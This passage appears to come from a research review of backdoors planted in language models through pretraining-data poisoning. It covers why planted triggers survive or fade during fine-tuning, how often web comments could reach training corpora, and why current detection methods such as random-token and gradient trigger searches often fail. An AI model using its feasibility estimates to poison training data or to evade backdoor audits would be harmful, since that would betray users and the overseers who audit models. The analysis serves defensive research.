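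Coverage is a weaker explanation for Hu and colleagues' command backdoor. About half of the agents' SFT examples were command-line tasks, which presumably included many ordinary file paths. If similar prompts were enough to erase the backdoor, the trigger based on a company's name in a file path should have been more vulnerable than the string of unusual characters, but it was far more durable. The agents had also learned a general pattern rather than a list of paths. After SFT, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model was 92.0% on paths absent from the poison and 92.2% on paths the model had seen. The two triggers had different test prompts, which weakens the comparison, but the result is still hard to explain by coverage alone.

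### Narrow minima

The formula for a single step leaves out the curvature of the backdoor loss. If clean training moves the weights by a total of d, a better approximation is

L_bd(θ + d) ≈ L_bd(θ) + g_bd · d + ½ dᵀHd

H describes how quickly the gradient changes in each direction. A thoroughly planted backdoor lies near a minimum of its loss, where g_bd is close to zero and the last term matters most. If the minimum is narrow, even a small change in the weights can raise the loss sharply, regardless of what the clean data are about. Doubling the change in the same direction quadruples the last term.

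Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, report that ordinary poisoning often leaves a model in a narrow minimum, where even modest changes during SFT can remove the backdoor. They planted backdoors that trigger insults or refusals in three models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, then trained the models on film reviews, mathematics problems or general instructions. Backdoors in broader minima were more persistent.

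Unlike conflict and coverage, this account explains how unrelated training can erase a backdoor. Training on harmless instructions removed Souly and colleagues' jailbreak, and higher learning rates removed the hostile phrase much faster in the Llama replication. RL left Zhan and colleagues' password leak almost unchanged, as one would expect if its very low learning rate barely moved the weights.

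Narrow minima alone do not explain why gibberish survived in Zhang and colleagues' models. Perhaps a behavior learned from documents scattered through pretraining has already withstood large changes to the weights, so what remains at the end of pretraining lies in a broader minimum. This is a guess, because Zhao and colleagues studied only backdoors planted by fine-tuning. The effect of curvature is also hard to separate from that of the backdoor's strength, because more training on the poisoned data could both lower the backdoor loss and broaden the minimum.

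### Model capability

A larger model may be better at learning, retaining, or carrying out a planted behavior. Harmon and colleagues' results suggest that retention improves only moderately with size. The larger Qwen2.5 model lost 9% of its prior knowledge, and the smaller one lost 17%. That difference is much too small to explain why the success rate of Hu and colleagues' command after post-training rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Most of that increase more likely comes from better learning during pretraining.

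Larger models do not always retain backdoors better. Zhan and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter agent kept less of its backdoor than the 7-billion-parameter one, although planting the backdoor had badly damaged the larger model. In the Llama replication, the smaller model had the most durable backdoor.

Capability matters most for behaviors that a weak model cannot perform, and Zhang and colleagues' models may have been too weak to produce a coherent jailbreak but not too weak to produce gibberish. The difference between the jailbreak and gibberish results, which inspired much of the case for the conflict explanation, may therefore reflect what the models could learn more than what safety training erased.

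## What released models and web data show

Researchers planted every backdoor described so far, so they knew its trigger and could test directly whether it survived. Only an attacker would know the trigger for a backdoor in a model in public use. A limited search found no public confirmation that any deployed model carries a malicious backdoor from its pretraining data.

The usual examples of the threat don't show that poisoned pretraining data has planted a backdoor in a released model. Lakera, an AI security company, describes a DeepSeek model that learned from hidden prompts in GitHub code comments to give an attacker's planted responses whenever a certain phrase appeared. That account concerns a fine-tuned model, so it would not be a pretraining case even if someone confirmed it. heise online's *Data Poison in LLMs* names the Russian "Pravda" network as a campaign to get propaganda into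 AI training data. The campaign's aim is not evidence that it affected any model, and propaganda seems more likely to shift the views a model expresses than to plant a trigger.

### From a web comment to a training corpus

Poisoned text has to reach the training data before it can affect a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text posted in public comment sections would get that far. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

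P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment captured) × P(page passes filters)

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open pretraining corpora, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In the archived copies, they replaced the comments with short questions and answers as stand-ins for poison. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of these. The researchers then applied the filters used for Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. Rules on features such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, a language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of the remainder, for a combined pass rate of 5.5%. Multiplying the rates for comments (3.4%), extraction (71.9%) and filtering (5.5%) gives an estimate that about 0.13% of pages could carry a planted comment into the training data.

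The filters did little to distinguish poisoned pages, since 7.2% of pages with their original comments also passed. They evaluate whole pages, and a short comment hardly changes the page.

If 0.13% of attempts succeed, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 documents into the corpus, which was enough to plant a gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' base models. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. They also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 (0.067% of documents), but this comparison assumes that the attacker tries every page in the crawl.

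The true rate could well be lower. The researchers posted only to copies of sites on their own machines, to avoid harming the real ones, so they couldn't account for defenses against automated posting that aren't visible in a page's code. The estimate also covers only one set of filters, and AI companies may crawl and filter differently.

The chance that poisoned text will affect a model also depends on the type of poison. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish and prompt-repetition poison but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to shift beliefs. Gibberish survived post-training at very low doses in Zhang and colleagues' models, so the most persistent behavior may be among the least likely to enter a model in the first place.

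Poison that enters a corpus also may not survive in a model. Graf and colleagues tested survival separately by pretraining small models on Dolma 3 web text with a controlled amount of poison that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then ran clean SFT on chat and safety examples. The table shows how many percentage points more often the poisoned models preferred the favored company than clean models did, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

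| Parameters | Base model | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The base models all learned the preference about equally well, but the larger ones lost more of it in SFT. By contrast, the command planted by Hu and colleagues succeeded more often in larger models. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the shift after SFT was between 2.3 and 3.3 points at all three poisoning rates, although the highest rate was a hundred times the lowest. With only three pairs of companies, a shift that small may be due to chance.

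Zhang and colleagues' belief shifts persisted better, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They spread their 0.1% of poisoned data over 100 comparisons, while Graf and colleagues used the same share on a single pair, so the dose cannot explain the difference. The clean data may explain it, because Graf and colleagues used a newer SFT collection, but nobody has tested both collections on the same poisoned model.

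### Two accidents in released chat models

Two known faults in released assistants resemble surviving backdoors, although nobody planted them.

Some unusual behavior comes from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers fix its vocabulary before training, using a sample of text. If the sample differs from the training data, some tokens hardly ever appear in training. *SolidGoldMagikarp* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) identified such tokens in OpenAI's GPT models, including one for a Reddit username. When asked to repeat these tokens, the models gave replies that included unrelated words, evasions and insults. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) later searched for such tokens automatically and found them in many other models.

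Instruction tuning was unlikely to fix this fault. In many models, a training example gives no gradient to the input embedding of a token it doesn't contain, so tuning on ordinary conversations that lack the token leaves its embedding almost unchanged. A backdoor with a rare trigger may get some of the same protection, but only for the input embeddings of the trigger itself.

The model produces broken output because it learned too little about the token, whereas a backdoor requires it to learn a particular response. These tokens are therefore evidence that post-training can leave a model's response to an unusual input unchanged, but not that it would preserve a planted association.

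Memorized text is a closer analogue to a backdoor because the model learned something specific during pretraining. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It often eventually switched to unrelated text, some of it copied word for word from web pages. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages with about $200 of queries. ChatGPT rarely recited such text in normal conversation, so chat training had evidently suppressed the recitation without removing the text from the model.

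This is still not a backdoor, because nobody trained the model to answer that request with those passages. The request seems to have pushed the model out of its usual chat behavior, and it then produced text it had memorized. A jailbreak or a malicious command, by contrast, has to work within that behavior.

Developers now check for memorization. According to *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), the evaluations of Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2 measured how much of sampled training passages the models could reproduce. In the paper's own experiments with canaries, which are artificial strings added to training data to measure memorization, a few copies very late in training could leave a stronger trace than many copies earlier. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's pretraining run, canaries made of rare tokens were the easiest to memorize, and showing one 16 times instead of once doubled its measured privacy risk.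 Timing and rarity may matter for planted behaviors too, but reciting a string is much simpler than applying a behavior to new requests.

### Searching for an unknown backdoor

The lack of confirmed cases would be reassuring if auditors could reliably find backdoors. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this on about 800 backdoored models, which they made by fine-tuning six assistants with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviors included complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe and writing negatively about a named person.

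The defender in this benchmark has the model's weights and knows which behavior to look for, but does not have the training data or a trusted clean copy of the model, and does not know the trigger or whether there is one. In a separate account of the work, Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender has to know the target behavior because every model contains countless harmless patterns that work like triggers. For example, a request to answer in Spanish reliably changes the language of the reply.

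The simplest method was to try about 24,000 random tokens one at a time and rank them by how often they produced the unwanted behavior. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Some of the misses involved backdoors that the models had barely learned. But the researchers had added the trigger to the candidates, which a real defender could not do. Trying every three-token phrase from a list of that size would mean testing about 14 trillion candidates.

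Methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never found the planted one. They found jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model misbehave even though nobody planted them. In one poisoned Llama model, half of the random tokens made the model comply with harmful requests at least 53% of the time, so a high success rate did not prove that a token was the trigger. Another method measured how strongly an input interfered with the weights responsible for refusal, which helped separate planted triggers from jailbreaks. In a separate account by Hughes and colleagues, a version of this method recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

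*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, an abstract for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor itself. Even flagging may be less useful in practice. Some poisoned models' scores on a truthfulness test differed by up to 10 points from matching clean models' scores, but a defender in this benchmark has no clean model for comparison. Hughes and colleagues also consider their quick fine-tuning unrealistic, because it often left obvious side effects. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' pretrained gibberish backdoor did not noticeably affect replies without the trigger.

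Other detection methods depend on conditions that a poisoned base model might not meet. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that an auditor can often read part of a trigger from a fine-tuned model's weights. The method requires a trusted base model, so it doesn't help if the attacker poisoned the base model itself. An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it without weakening the backdoor. Microsoft found that backdoored models tend to leak their poisoning data, so auditors may be able to search for triggers as they would for other memorized text. Hughes and colleagues note that one such method, by Bullwinkel and colleagues, assumes a single fixed phrase at the start of every prompt.

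A failed search is only weak evidence that a model is clean. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 2% chance that a model has a backdoor and uses a test that finds half of all backdoors. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 1%. For a model that nobody has searched, the lack of a reported backdoor is even weaker evidence. Reports could be absent because such attacks are rare or fail, or because a few succeeded and nobody has used the triggers yet.

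### Harmless backdoors planted on purpose

Zhang and colleagues proposed that developers plant harmless backdoors in large pretraining runs, at several poisoning rates, and measure them at the end of post-training. Developers would learn which backdoors survive a realistic training process without waiting for an attack, and researchers could test detection methods on the models.

At least two developers have planted such backdoors in large models. In *Gaperon* (2025), a French team describes a family of English-French models with two triggers, each made of three Latin words. One switches the output from English to French and the other from English to German. The team spread 25,600 examples of each through the pretraining data and used each example once. The 24-billion-parameter model switched language in about 99% of tests. Souly and colleagues' experiment used 250 documents, about a hundredth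 as many, so the Gaperon result gives little evidence of the minimum a large model needs. The family also includes a version with SFT, which researchers could use to test whether the backdoors survive that training.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used the models to study the attention heads that language-switching triggers share with ordinary language processing. Of the ten heads that mattered most for each trigger, between three and six were also among the top ten for the output language. A detection method that looks for unusual internal activity might miss a backdoor that works through such ordinary components. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also work this way.

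The Swiss project behind *Apertus* (2025) designed its test to study whether planted behaviors survive post-training. Its models have 8 and 70 billion parameters and were trained on more than 13 trillion tokens. The developers planted a trigger meant to make the models reply in German, along with false facts about Pokémon, and reinforced neither in post-training. They have published the poisoned documents, but there seems to be no published result on whether the behaviors survived.

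A negative result would be hard to interpret. The German trigger appeared in only 50 conversations, each shown twice, and Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor failed with 100 documents, so the model may never have learned the behavior. The developers also deliberately chose behaviors that later training could easily overwrite. Even a positive result would be weak evidence about jailbreaks, because safety training does not discourage replies in German.

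A third project, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), planted 60,000 test documents in its training mix, or 0.01% of the total. Some contain unique triggers and others describe fictional science. The researchers did not pursue the poisoning experiments, but the documents are still in the data they released, so anyone who pretrains a model on the full mix will also train it on those triggers.
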